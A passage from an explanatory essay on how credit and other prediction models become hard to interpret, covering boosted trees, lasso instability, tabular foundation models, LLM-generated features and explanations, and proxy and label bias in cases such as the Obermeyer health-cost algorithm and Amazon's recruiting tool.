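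Each of these trees fits on one line, but the twelfth makes sense only as a correction to the first eleven. In the records, 30% of recent movers defaulted, compared with 13% of the others, so the tree's 0.8-point figure does not measure their extra risk. In a model of 500 trees, the 300th might lower the scores of heavy users with no late payments by a fraction of a point. That would mean only that the first 299 trees had scored the group slightly too high, and its members could still be risky.

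If each tree contains only one question, a person can add together all the trees that split on credit use and draw the total as one graph. Doing the same for each other feature reduces 500 trees on three features to three graphs. This no longer works in ordinary boosted models, whose trees usually contain several questions each. A tree with three levels of questions has up to eight end groups, so 500 trees can contain 4,000 different numbers, and an applicant's score is the sum of 500 of them. If the trees use 50 cut-offs on each of 20 features, they divide applicants into as many as 10³⁴ possible combinations. A person could print the model and check any one score by hand, but could not work through the whole rule.

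In the abstract of his paper, Friedman calls boosted trees "interpretable", and he presents tools for interpreting them. His claim is defensible if interpreting a model means using separate tools to get useful summaries, such as how much the predictions depend on each feature overall. But such a summary leaves out most of what happened among the 500 numbers behind one person's score.

### Combinations that nobody requested

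Much of the difficulty comes from interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In the lender's tree, the effect of a recent move depends on how much of their credit limit borrowers use. Among those who used 75% or less, 16% of recent movers defaulted, compared with 2% of the others. Among those who used more than 75%, 8 out of 15 recent movers and 7 out of 15 others defaulted, so moving made almost no difference.

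In a logistic regression, an analyst has to propose each interaction. With 20 features there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, far too many to consider one by one. A tree finds some of these combinations because it searches again within each branch. The lender's learner used time at the address in only one of the two branches, which amounts to an interaction.

This helps with accuracy, but it means that "How much did my address count against me?" may have no general answer. The first applicant's address didn't count at all, at least in the small tree. For someone with the same address history who uses 30% of the limit, the address makes the difference between 16% and 2%. In a boosted model, its effect could depend on a dozen other facts about the person.

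The search can also miss an interaction between features. Suppose the lender has two yes-or-no features that divide its 100 borrowers into four groups of 25. Two people defaulted in each group where the answers match, and eight defaulted in each group where they differ. Splitting on either feature alone gives two groups of 50 with 10 defaulters each, which does not lower the impurity. Splitting on both would lower it from 0.32 to 0.29, but a learner that evaluates only one split at a time has no basis for making the first one. A combination that is missing from a tree may therefore still be present in the data.

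### When similar features change places

Lenders often hold several features that measure nearly the same thing. For example, the share of the credit limit in use and the total card balance tend to rise and fall together. According to the glmnet documentation, the lasso tends to pick one of several correlated features and discard the others.

Suppose the correlation between these two is 0.98, both are standardised, and each would get a weight of about half if it were the only feature: 0.50 for the share of the limit and 0.49 for the balance. With λ at 0.10, the lasso gives the share of the limit a weight of 0.40. That already accounts for 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.392 of the balance's 0.49. The remaining 0.098 is just under the penalty, so the balance gets a weight of zero. In another sample of borrowers the two starting figures could be 0.49 and 0.50. The balance would then get 0.40 and the share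 of the limit zero. Since the two features are almost interchangeable, nearly everyone's score would stay about the same, but an applicant who asked what had counted against her would hear a different answer. (Equally accurate models can also disagree about the scores themselves.)

Ridge regression avoids this because it penalises squared weights. If two features are identical, giving one a weight of 0.40 adds 0.16 to the penalty, while giving each 0.20 adds only 0.08, so ridge splits the weight between them. Under the lasso, the penalty is 0.40 either way. The elastic net mixes the two penalties, and with an even mixture it tends to keep or drop a group of correlated features together.

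Trees have a similar problem. Once a tree has split on the share of the limit, the balance adds little in either branch and may never appear. A boosted model may use one feature in some trees and the other in the rest, so each seems about half as important as the thing they both measure. This affects rankings like the one Schwartz and colleagues used to cut their list of credit features to ten. If several features carry much the same information, another sample of loans might put different ones in the top ten.

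Stability selection runs the lasso on many random subsamples and keeps the features selected in a large enough share of them. In *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022), Faletto and Bien show that this procedure has a structural problem with highly correlated features, which "split the vote". They studied a simple model with two highly correlated, equally relevant features and a third that is less relevant. According to the summary in *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025), as the sample grows without limit, the lasso selects each of the two better features about half the time and the weaker one almost always. A lender that kept only features selected at least 60% of the time would then drop the two better predictors and keep the weaker one. Correlation alone can cause this, even without thousands of features.

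That is a good reason not to treat a feature's selection as evidence that it causes default. Drawing a different sample of past borrowers may change which feature is selected, but it does not change what makes people default. Faletto and Bien's model of why features are correlated suggests another reason. The variable that matters may be missing from the data, and the observed features may be imperfect measurements of it. For instance, financial strain could raise both the balance and the share of the limit in use. The lasso might then select either one, and lowering the selected one would not necessarily make anyone less likely to default.

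Statisticians can make the selection more repeatable. In *A Stable Lasso*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) vary the penalty from feature to feature, using a ranking of predictive power that accounts for correlation, and report that selection becomes more stable. This would help a lender give applicants consistent reasons. But the ranking measures how well features predict, so even a feature that the method selected in every sample could be a stand-in for something else.

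### How well boosted trees predict

Lenders accept these difficulties largely for accuracy. Boosted trees have long been the usual choice for tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a feature. In benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, they still appear to be among the best methods but no longer clearly ahead.

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. When they tuned each model's settings in the ordinary way, CatBoost, a version of gradient boosting, came first. When they then averaged the predictions of several differently tuned versions of each model, neural networks were the strongest on average, although LightGBM, another version of gradient boosting, was among the top three. Averaging makes a model harder to read, since the best boosted entry is a blend of many boosted models. On smaller datasets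 the leaders were tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions for a new one without further training.

A much larger comparison, *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), came out almost even. It compared the best result from each family of models on each of 1,815 datasets. Boosted trees won on 31.6% of them, conventional neural networks on 33.9% and the foundation model TabPFN on 34.5%. The models ran on default or standard settings, so the result is weak evidence of what a bank's specialists could achieve with careful tuning. A language model also did much of the dataset screening, whereas Erickson and colleagues inspected their datasets by hand. Boosted trees tended to win when the features were more skewed, with most values bunched together and a few very large ones. Incomes and card balances are often skewed in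 this way, which may be one reason trees suit lending.

The amount of data seems to matter more. In *Beyond IID* (2026), Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues tested 11 models on 142 datasets. Foundation models were competitive or better with up to 100,000 training rows. Tuned boosted trees and conventional neural networks did better on larger datasets and when predicting for groups absent from the training data, such as a new country or hospital. Several of the researchers helped create the foundation models they tested, and some work for a company that develops them, as they disclose. Their finding about large datasets is more convincing because it goes against their interests.

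A benchmark should match how the model will be used. Someone looking for fraud among past transactions can test a model on a random sample of them, but someone trying to stop new fraud should test it on transactions later than the training data, because a random sample can make the model look better than it will be in use. A lender deciding on new applications should likewise test on later data.

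In *Seldon TFM family* (2026), the company Neuralk-AI reports that by 16 November 2026 foundation models had moved ahead of tuned tree ensembles on TabArena's public leaderboard, with its own model, Seldon, fourth among 109 entries. The company has a product to sell, but the ranking comes from the official leaderboard. The leaderboard covers datasets suited to random test samples. Its ratings reflect how often a model beats the others, not by how much, so a model could rank far higher while predicting only slightly better.

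The advice is less settled for lending. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* recommends boosted trees for datasets with many categorical features (those that record a type, such as occupation) and for datasets with yes-or-no labels and more than about 44,000 rows. It presents these only as tendencies. Many lenders' records would fit that description. But Jiang and colleagues found that conventional neural networks tended to do better on datasets with a high share of categorical features. Purucker and colleagues looked at features with many categories and found no significant disadvantage for foundation models after allowing for dataset size.

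Neither the comparison behind Mindful Modeler's advice nor the one by Jiang and colleagues included logistic regression. A lender therefore cannot learn from either one how much accuracy it would lose by keeping a formula whose weights people can read.

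## How neural networks and language models build variables nobody named

Decision trees and logistic regression use the columns a lender gives them, so every question in a tree and every weight in a regression refers to a named column, such as late payments. A neural network first combines the columns into new variables and predicts from those. Researchers call these variables a learned representation because the network computes them without anyone defining them in advance.

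### One hidden unit

Suppose the invented lender trains a small network on its three features. Each is on a standard scale, where 0 is the average borrower and 1 is one standard deviation above average. One hidden unit might compute

h = max(0, 0.9 use − 0.6 months + 0.4 late − 0.2)

Here "use" is the share of the credit limit in use, "months" is the time at the address and "late" is the number of late payments. The "max" replaces any negative result with zero. If use is 1, months is 0.5 and late is 1, the unit gives 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.8.

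The name "financial strain" would not describe this unit precisely, because different kinds of borrower can get the same value from it. A borrower with use at 0, months at −1 and late at 1 also gets 0.8. That borrower is an average user of credit who moved recently, while the first borrower is a heavy user who has lived at the same address for longer than average.

The next layer combines such mixtures. Suppose a second unit computes k = max(0, 0.7 late + 0.2 months − 0.5 use + 0.1), which is 0.4 for the heavy user, and the output is

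log-odds of default = −1.4 + 1.5h − 0.5k

Her log-odds are −0.4, a default probability of 40%. The effect of credit use in this model depends on which units are above zero. If both are, credit use raises the log-odds by 1.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.60 per standard deviation. If only k is zero, the rate is 1.35. If only h is zero, it is 0.25, and if both are zero, credit use has no effect. With 25 such units and three features, up to 2,626 combinations of active and inactive units are possible, each with its own set of rates. Deeper networks feed the mixtures into further units, which mix them again.

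The learner sets these weights by gradient descent, in small steps as in logistic regression, but works backwards through the layers. Suppose the heavy user defaulted. Raising her log-odds would lower the log-loss at a rate of 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. The output multiplies h by 1.5, so raising h would lower the loss at a rate of 1.5 × 0.60 = 0.90. The learner changes each weight inside h by 0.90 times the input it multiplies, times a step size, here 0.1. The weight on use goes from 0.9 to 0.99, the weight on late payments from 0.4 to 0.49, the weight on months from −0.6 to −0.555, and the constant from −0.2 to −0.11. These changes alone raise her score from 40% to 51%. In practice the learner adjusts every weight in the network at once, and repeats this many times over the whole set of borrowers.

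This calculation doesn't check whether h stands for anything. The weight on months changed because this borrower's value was positive and a larger h would have reduced the error. A network that spread financial strain over ten units, each of which also carried part of something else, could have the same loss as a network with a single unit for it. Training didn't require the hidden units in Burrell's digit network to match strokes or loops either. The review *New frontiers in domain-inspired radiomics and radiogenomics* describes the same result in networks that analyse medical scans, whose learned features often don't correspond to anything readily understood in the image.

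### Race in medical images

Neural networks have also found information in medical images that experts could not see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists widely believed to be almost impossible to tell from a scan. They used nine datasets, the three largest of which together held chest X-rays of about 209,000 patients. They tested the chest X-ray networks on unseen images from the same dataset and on images from the other datasets. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms.

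The team then tried to find out what the networks were using. They checked whether other facts about the patients could predict race equally well, and whether the networks still worked when part of the image was missing:

| What the model received | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | Up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-rays without bone-density information | 0.94–0.96 |
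| Images with the regions that seemed most important covered | At least 0.67 |

No part of the image was essential. In most cases, the network predicted race almost as well from one ninth of a chest X-ray as from the whole. When a filter removed everything except fine detail, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray, but the network still predicted race well.

Gichoya and colleagues say in their abstract that proxies do not explain the result. In their discussion, they say more cautiously that they could not identify a feature that explained it, which is all the experiments can support. Disease may have contributed something, since a network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each group had an AUC of only 0.75. But balancing the data may also have left fewer images to learn from.

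Later work has found part of the answer in how hospitals take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites two studies. Burns and colleagues predicted race from the number of pixels at each grey level, ignoring all shapes, and Lotter traced much of the signal to technical settings such as the angle of view. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays that a classifier had confidently assigned to White or Asian patients. It found differences such as the position of breathing tubes, and attributed the predictions largely to non-biological factors. But a difference between two sets of images does not prove that the classifier relied on it.

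*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race from heart ultrasound less accurately than age or sex and did not transfer well between institutions. The predictions seemed to rely on known differences between the patient groups. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports that networks could identify race from heart MRI scans even after researchers had removed the heart from the image, apparently by using body fat and image artefacts.

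Gichoya and colleagues trained all their networks to predict race. A network trained to detect disease might contain the same information without using it. To test for the information, researchers freeze a disease network's internal variables and train a small extra model, called a probe, to predict race from them. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* used this method and found significant information about age, race and sex across several diseases and kinds of image. Sutariya and Petersen's disease network gave a race AUC of only 0.64, and 0.62 on images from another hospital. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC at the other hospital to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis.

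Recovering race from a network with a probe is weak evidence that the network uses race to diagnose. Sutariya and Petersen cite Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in networks trained for a single disease as in one trained on ordinary photographs, which was never trained to diagnose. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so lenders with purely numerical data also face the question of whether a model uses race.

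### Predicting without fitting a rule

A neural network trained on 70 borrowers would probably overfit badly. Tabular foundation models avoid this by doing nearly all their learning on other tables. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained TabPFN on around 100 million computer-generated tables (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, *Nature*, 2025).

To make each table, the program draws a random diagram of causes and effects and feeds random numbers through it. It picks some points in the diagram as features and another as the label. It then hides some of the labels, and the network learns to predict them from the rest of the table. After millions of these exercises, the network's weights are fixed. To score an applicant, the lender gives the network her row along with the rows and outcomes of the 70 past borrowers. The network compares values across features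 and across borrowers and returns a probability in a single pass. On datasets of up to 10,000 rows, the network took 2.8 seconds and outperformed a combination of the strongest rival methods that had been tuned for four hours.

With TabPFN, the rule that scores the applicant exists only in the combination of the model's weights and the lender's 70 records. The weights are the same for a bank as for a chemistry laboratory and contain nothing about either, whereas the 0.7 for late payments in the logistic regression summarised what had happened to the lender's borrowers. Removing one borrower from the table can therefore change TabPFN's rule immediately.

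With TabPFN, experts also lose the ability to say exactly how the learning procedure works. They can do this for a boosted model, however obscure, because people wrote the algorithm that picks each split. Hollmann and colleagues describe TabPFN as a learning algorithm that is itself learned. People designed the training and the made-up tables used in it, but the procedure that uses data on past borrowers to make a prediction is inside a neural network.

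For lenders, the most relevant test comes from Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, who compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. TabPFN-3, a 2026 version, had the highest AUC in 25 of 70 comparisons. The best conventional method, CatBoost, led in four. They included logistic regression, so their results give some idea of what a readable formula costs in accuracy:

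| Setting | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 750 borrowers | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% of borrowers default | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

The largest gap, 0.067, means that out of 100 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, TabPFN-3 ranks about seven more correctly than the formula does. Compared with CatBoost, the formula ranges from 0.054 worse to slightly better. TabPFN-3's advantage over CatBoost also shrinks with more records. With 30,000 borrowers, TabPFN-3 scores 0.763 and CatBoost 0.754.

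TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, while logistic regression was off by 0.08. If the error were the same for everyone, an applicant with a true risk of 21% would score 19.6% and get a loan from a lender that rejects applicants above 20%. Baesens and colleagues note that the error matters less if a lender only ranks applicants, and that a separate calibration step can correct it. They leave open how well such corrections work when there are few defaults to learn from.

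The models are changing quickly. Prior Labs, TabPFN's developer, released another version in September 2026. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that it has 220 million weights and can handle a million rows. The classification version of TabPFN-3 has 53 million weights, and that of the *Nature* model has 7 million. The company reports first place on seven benchmarks, ahead of rivals such as TabICLv2 and TabFM. It concedes that combinations of tuned conventional neural networks still do best on large datasets and when the test cases come from a later period, as they would in lending. On later data with no more than 100,000 rows, however, it claims to match them. In November, *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) still listed versions 3 and 3.5 as the latest two. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*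 reports that such models did no better than older methods.

### What is left to inspect

An inspector can still examine the past cases the lender supplies, how the lender prepares them, which version of the network it runs, and how scores change when an application changes. Baesens and colleagues want validators to examine the general-purpose network separately from a lender's use of it, and to check again whenever the weights or software change. They also ask whether late payments count heavily against an applicant because of this lender's borrowers or because of a pattern the network learned from made-up tables, a question that does not arise for an ordinary credit model.

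Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* that the *Nature* version of TabPFN behaves much like a weighted vote among past cases. In the tenth of its 12 blocks, it puts most of its weight on a handful of them. If it gave weights of 0.45 and 0.20 to two borrowers who defaulted and 0.35 to one who repaid, the vote would be 65% for default. Across 49 datasets, the vote's correlation with the model's own probabilities averaged 0.89. When the researchers made the weights in the tenth block equal, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common answer.

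A lender could use this to look up the most heavily weighted borrowers and check that their outcomes were recorded correctly. It would tell the applicant little, because the network's measure of similarity is itself learned, and knowing which past borrowers she resembles wouldn't show her which of her features made them similar. Biloš and colleagues also stress that their rules are simple descriptions that reproduce what the models do, "not claims about internal computation."

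The finding may not carry over to newer versions. TabICLv2 is about as accurate but behaves differently, assigning each case to the class with the nearest average. TabPFN-3 dropped the *Nature* version's design and adopted TabICL's way of compressing each row. Research also tends to lag behind releases. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), which describes itself as the first study to trace cause and effect inside such a model, examined version 2.5.

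Even a successful reading of a network's internals may apply to only one table. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) used probes to look for the coefficients of simple formulas inside the network. The probes worked within one fitted table but failed on others, so the network apparently has no fixed place or code for "the weight on this feature". A lender that found the effect of late payments this way might have to start again after updating its records.

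Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a tool that converts the network's predictions for a given task into a fixed model, either a small neural network or a collection of trees, that keeps most of the network's accuracy. An inspector can then test a rule that doesn't change, but a collection of trees is still hard to read.

### Features written by language models

At the invented lender, people chose the candidate features, and Burrell also counted this as human work. Language models can now do part of it. CAAFE ("context-aware automated feature engineering"), which Hollmann and others introduced in 2023, started this line of work. *Tabular Feature Discovery With Reasoning Type Exploration* (2025) describes how CAAFE gives a language model a description of the dataset, the meaning of each column and the prediction task, and repeatedly asks it for new features. The language model writes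 each feature as a short piece of code, and cross-validation tests whether it helps.

For the invented lender, a language model might propose a variable that multiplies the limit in use by the number of late payments. An analyst using logistic regression would have to add that variable by hand. The language model still depends on the columns people collected, but it can also use outside knowledge, for example by grouping occupations by whether it associates them with steady pay.

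CAAFE raised the average AUC on 14 datasets from 0.79 to 0.82, according to *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026). Later systems search differently. OCTree gives the language model a decision tree's rules as feedback, and LLM-FE keeps a population of candidate programs and improves them by something like natural selection. The system in *Tabular Feature Discovery With Reasoning Type Exploration* also learns which style of reasoning to prompt the model to use.

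It is less clear that the newer methods predict much better. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026) reports that its system scored 81.27 on one measure, against 80.99 for CAAFE, and 77.00 on another, against 78.00. The reported variation is 0.7 to 1.6 points, so neither difference is strong evidence that one system is better. *How Usable is Automated Feature Engineering for Tabular Data?* (2025) judged CAAFE too expensive to be usable and noted that it could not run locally, which would be a problem for a bank that must keep customer data in-house.

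These features are easier to inspect than hidden units, since each is a line of code that someone can read and reject. But *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* warns that experts often find them hard to interpret or validate. A language model can supply a sensible-sounding reason for any feature it proposes, but the feature stays in the scoring model because it lowered the error.

The measured gains come from benchmark datasets, so they don't show how widely lenders or employers have adopted the method. None of the ECB's workshop banks reported scoring borrowers with generative AI, but their analysts could still have used a language model to suggest features for an ordinary scorecard.

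### Language models as scorers

A language model can also score applicants. A program turns the applicant's row into a sentence, such as one saying that she uses 80% of her credit limit, has paid late twice and moved in ten months ago, and prompts the model to estimate how likely she is to repay. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) tried this with four openly available models and got AUCs between 0.59 and 0.67 for loan repayment. The models were small, with three to nine billion weights, so the results are poor evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 could do.

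A language model can generate reasons in plain English, which a boosted model cannot. But an explanation generated after the score is further text, and nothing in the process requires it to describe the computation that produced the score. People often mention late payments when they discuss credit, so the explanation may well include them whether or not they affected the score.

A lender can test a model's explanation for a score by changing the input. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 62% chance of default and lists her two late payments as the reason. The lender removes the late payments from the description and runs the model again. If the estimate only falls to 60%, but lowering her credit use to 30% brings it down to 35%, the explanation named the wrong feature. The test can mislead when either of two facts alone would produce a high score, because removing one then leaves the score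 unchanged.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* and *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) systematically compare the models' stated reasons with the results of SHAP, a feature-attribution method that estimates how much each input moved the output. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* treats the stated reasons as unverified claims, checks whether they match SHAP for individual applicants, and regards a mismatch as a reason for caution about using the model. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* cites Huang and colleagues (2023), who found that language models' explanations can be plausible without reflecting how the models reached their answers.

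Lenders can't yet explain a decision by looking at a model's internal variables. A probe might show that a language model's internal variables encode an applicant's address, but this would not establish that the address affected her score, as with race in the X-ray networks. Switching off part of the network can show that the part affects the score, but to explain one decision, researchers would also need to know what that part represents and what else contributed.

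In some proposals, a conventional model scores the applicant, SHAP lists each variable's contribution, and the language model only turns that list into a letter. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) distinguishes preserving a given ranking, as the language model must do here, from the harder task of working one out. The lender can easily check that the ranking was preserved by comparing the letter with the list, but an applicant who receives only the letter cannot. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) explains that lenders should check because a language model writes just as fluently when its account has no basis in the numbers, and a fluent wrong reason can persuade people more than the correct one.

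## What the chosen variables stand for

Even when a lender's letter correctly names the feature that counted most against an applicant, she may not know what that feature stands for. If it was her postcode, borrowers in her area may default more often because of something about the place, such as a large employer that closed, or only because of who lives there. The learning algorithm doesn't distinguish between the two, because it keeps whatever lowers the error on past cases.

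### A postcode that stands for a group

Suppose a second lender has records of 1,000 borrowers, 500 each from groups A and B, which might be two ethnic groups. The default rate was 10% in group A and 20% in group B. Eighty percent of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of the region, and the rest live in the south. Within each group, northerners and southerners defaulted at the same rate.

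If the lender includes both group and location, logistic regression gives group B a weight of 0.81 and location a weight of zero. In the north, 40 of the 400 borrowers from A and 20 of the 100 from B defaulted, or 12% overall. In the south, 10 of the 100 from A and 80 of the 400 from B defaulted, or 18% overall. If the lender deletes the group column, hoping to treat everyone alike, logistic regression gives living in the south a weight of 0.48. Location has become a proxy, a feature that carries information about another attribute, in this case group.

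With a threshold of 15%, this lender accepts everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south. It turns away the 100 southerners from group A, 90 of whom would repay, because most of their neighbours belong to group B. Anyone can read the weight of 0.48, but they can't tell from it that location makes no difference to repayment within either group.

Several weak proxies can together provide almost the same information as the missing column. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B also use a certain mobile network, and that within each group network use is unrelated to location or default. Of the 340 northerners on that network, 320 belong to group A, and 10.6% of the 340 default. Among the 340 southerners on other networks, 19.4% default. These rates are close to the groups' own 10% and 20%, although neither location nor network alone closely matches group.

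*Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) calls this redundant encoding. It cites Kelly and Mirpourian (2021), who found that in digital lending, phone hardware and network data track women's and men's economic status so closely that leaving out gender has very little effect.

### Asthma and pneumonia

A feature can also stand for the way people were treated. In the mid-1990s, a US research project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

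The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. If hospitals had instead sent asthmatics home because a model rated them low-risk, those patients would have lost the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

The fault lay in the data, even though the asthma column and the record of deaths could both have been accurate. The label recorded who died after receiving the usual care, but the project needed to know who would die without it. Test data from the same hospitals can't expose the problem, because the asthmatics in them also received intensive care. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that predicting such patterns gives a model high accuracy on the test set. He considers this model good for health insurers but thinks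 it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The project's researchers found the problem only because they had trained a readable model alongside the networks. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had the same fault, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

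When Caruana and colleagues applied a newer readable model to 14,199 of these patients, they found the asthma pattern again, and similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that patients in these last two groups had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. Patients with no result for a certain blood test also had a lower predicted risk. Doctors probably rarely order the test for people who look healthy, so a missing result would reflect a doctor's judgement that the patient looked healthy.

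They suggest setting the asthma term in the finished model to zero, or changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the asthma column and refitting would be less safe, because the new model could use wheezing, another of the 46 features, as a partial substitute for asthma, as happened with location and group.

Lending records can mislead in the same way. Suppose a loan officer accepted people with three late payments only if they had large savings, and the lender kept no record of savings. Most of these borrowers would have repaid, so a model trained on the records would give late payments too little weight. The lender would then accept people with three late payments and no savings.

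### Health costs and health needs

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) traced a large racial disparity in a commercial model to its label. US health systems use the model to find patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualify automatically. Tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

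The model's label was the total cost of a patient's care in the following year, a seemingly sensible stand-in for need because sicker people generally cost more. Although the model didn't receive race as a feature, at one hospital with 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score. In a simulated programme that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the gap closed, the share of Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

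A check of the model against its own label, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong, because it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care such as transport and work, distrust of the health system, and unequal treatment by doctors.

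To isolate the effect of the label, the team trained three models in the same way, again without race, and changed only what they predicted:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
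| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but had much less effect on how well the models found costly or sick people. Doctors made the final decisions on enrolment, but their review made little difference. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

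Obermeyer and colleagues could discover this because they had the model's inputs, scores and objective, and could link them to medical records. Outsiders who see only the decisions may find a disparity but can usually only guess at its cause. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost. The new label cut the measured bias by 84%, with the same features and training procedure.

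The invented lenders' label could fail similarly. If branch managers let some customers reschedule their payments before they miss three in a row, those customers never count as defaulters, however much financial trouble they are in. If managers do this more often for group A, its default rate will understate its members' financial trouble. Obermeyer and colleagues note more broadly that credit-scoring models predict outcomes related to income, and so incorporate disparities in jobs and pay.

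### Phones and email addresses

The fault is harder to find in *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), a study of online shoppers by Berg, Burg and colleagues. They examined more than 250,000 purchases from a German furniture retailer that shipped goods first and collected payment later. Each purchase came with a credit bureau score and a few facts that any website can collect, such as the customer's device, email provider and time of purchase.

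These facts predicted unpaid bills slightly better than the bureau score, with an AUC of 0.696 against 0.683. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.736. Customers on Android phones defaulted almost twice as often as those on iPhones. Customers with addresses from T-Online, a relatively expensive German internet provider, defaulted less often than average, and those with Yahoo or Hotmail addresses defaulted more often.

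The label suited the retailer's purpose because it recorded whether people paid, so any fault would lie in the features. Owning an iPhone is a sign of higher income, which the retailer could not otherwise observe, but it may also be a sign of age, gender or ethnicity. The economists went looking for these correlations with data that the company supplied, whereas the pneumonia researchers found the one with asthma by chance. A refused customer would have had no reason to suspect that her choice of email provider had counted against her.

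### Amazon's recruiting tool

In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental system that gave job applicants one to five stars. The company had trained its models on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. According to Reuters' sources, the models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs.

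Amazon's staff noticed by 2015 that the ratings for technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. They edited the models to ignore the terms they had found, but could not be sure that other words weren't having the same effect. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The public learned of the problem only because people who knew about the project told a journalist.

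The shortage of women in the data may not be enough to explain the result, though people often blame it. If the models predicted whom Amazon had hired, "women's" would get a negative weight only if applicants with that word on their CVs had been hired less often than others with similar CVs. In that case the main fault was in the label, and the models used the words to reproduce it. This is a guess, because the published account doesn't make clear what the label was. Obermeyer and colleagues observe that hiring models generally predict employers' decisions or supervisors' ratings, which racial and gender biases affect.

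### Comparing approval rates

Outsiders often look for such problems by comparing how often different groups are approved. The approval-rate ratio, also called the disparate-impact ratio, is one group's approval rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Auditors often treat a value below 0.8 as a warning sign, although legal tests of discrimination involve more than this number.

The lender that accepted only northerners approved 80% of group A and 20% of group B, so the ratio of its approval rates is 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. If it raised its threshold from 15% to 20%, it would accept everyone and the ratio would be 1, with no change to the model. The ratio therefore depends on both the model and the threshold, and two lenders using identical scores can get very different ratios.

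A low ratio also does not show what caused it. In a discussion paper on fairness, the French banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026), distinguishes between disparity, bias and discrimination. It argues that a disparity is not necessarily discrimination, because calling it that requires a judgement about norms and context.

### When a proxy is also informative

Lenders can defend many proxies by arguing that a feature may track group membership and still carry real information about repayment. Suppose a third lender has the same two groups with the same default rates, but uses late payments instead of location. In group A, 20% of people have paid late, compared with 60% in group B. In both groups, 30% of those who paid late defaulted, compared with 5% of the others. This gives 50 defaults in group A and 100 in group B, as before.

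| | Living in the south | Having paid late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of group A / group B | 20% / 80% | 20% / 60% |
| Default rate with / without the feature, everyone | 18% / 12% | 30% / 5% |
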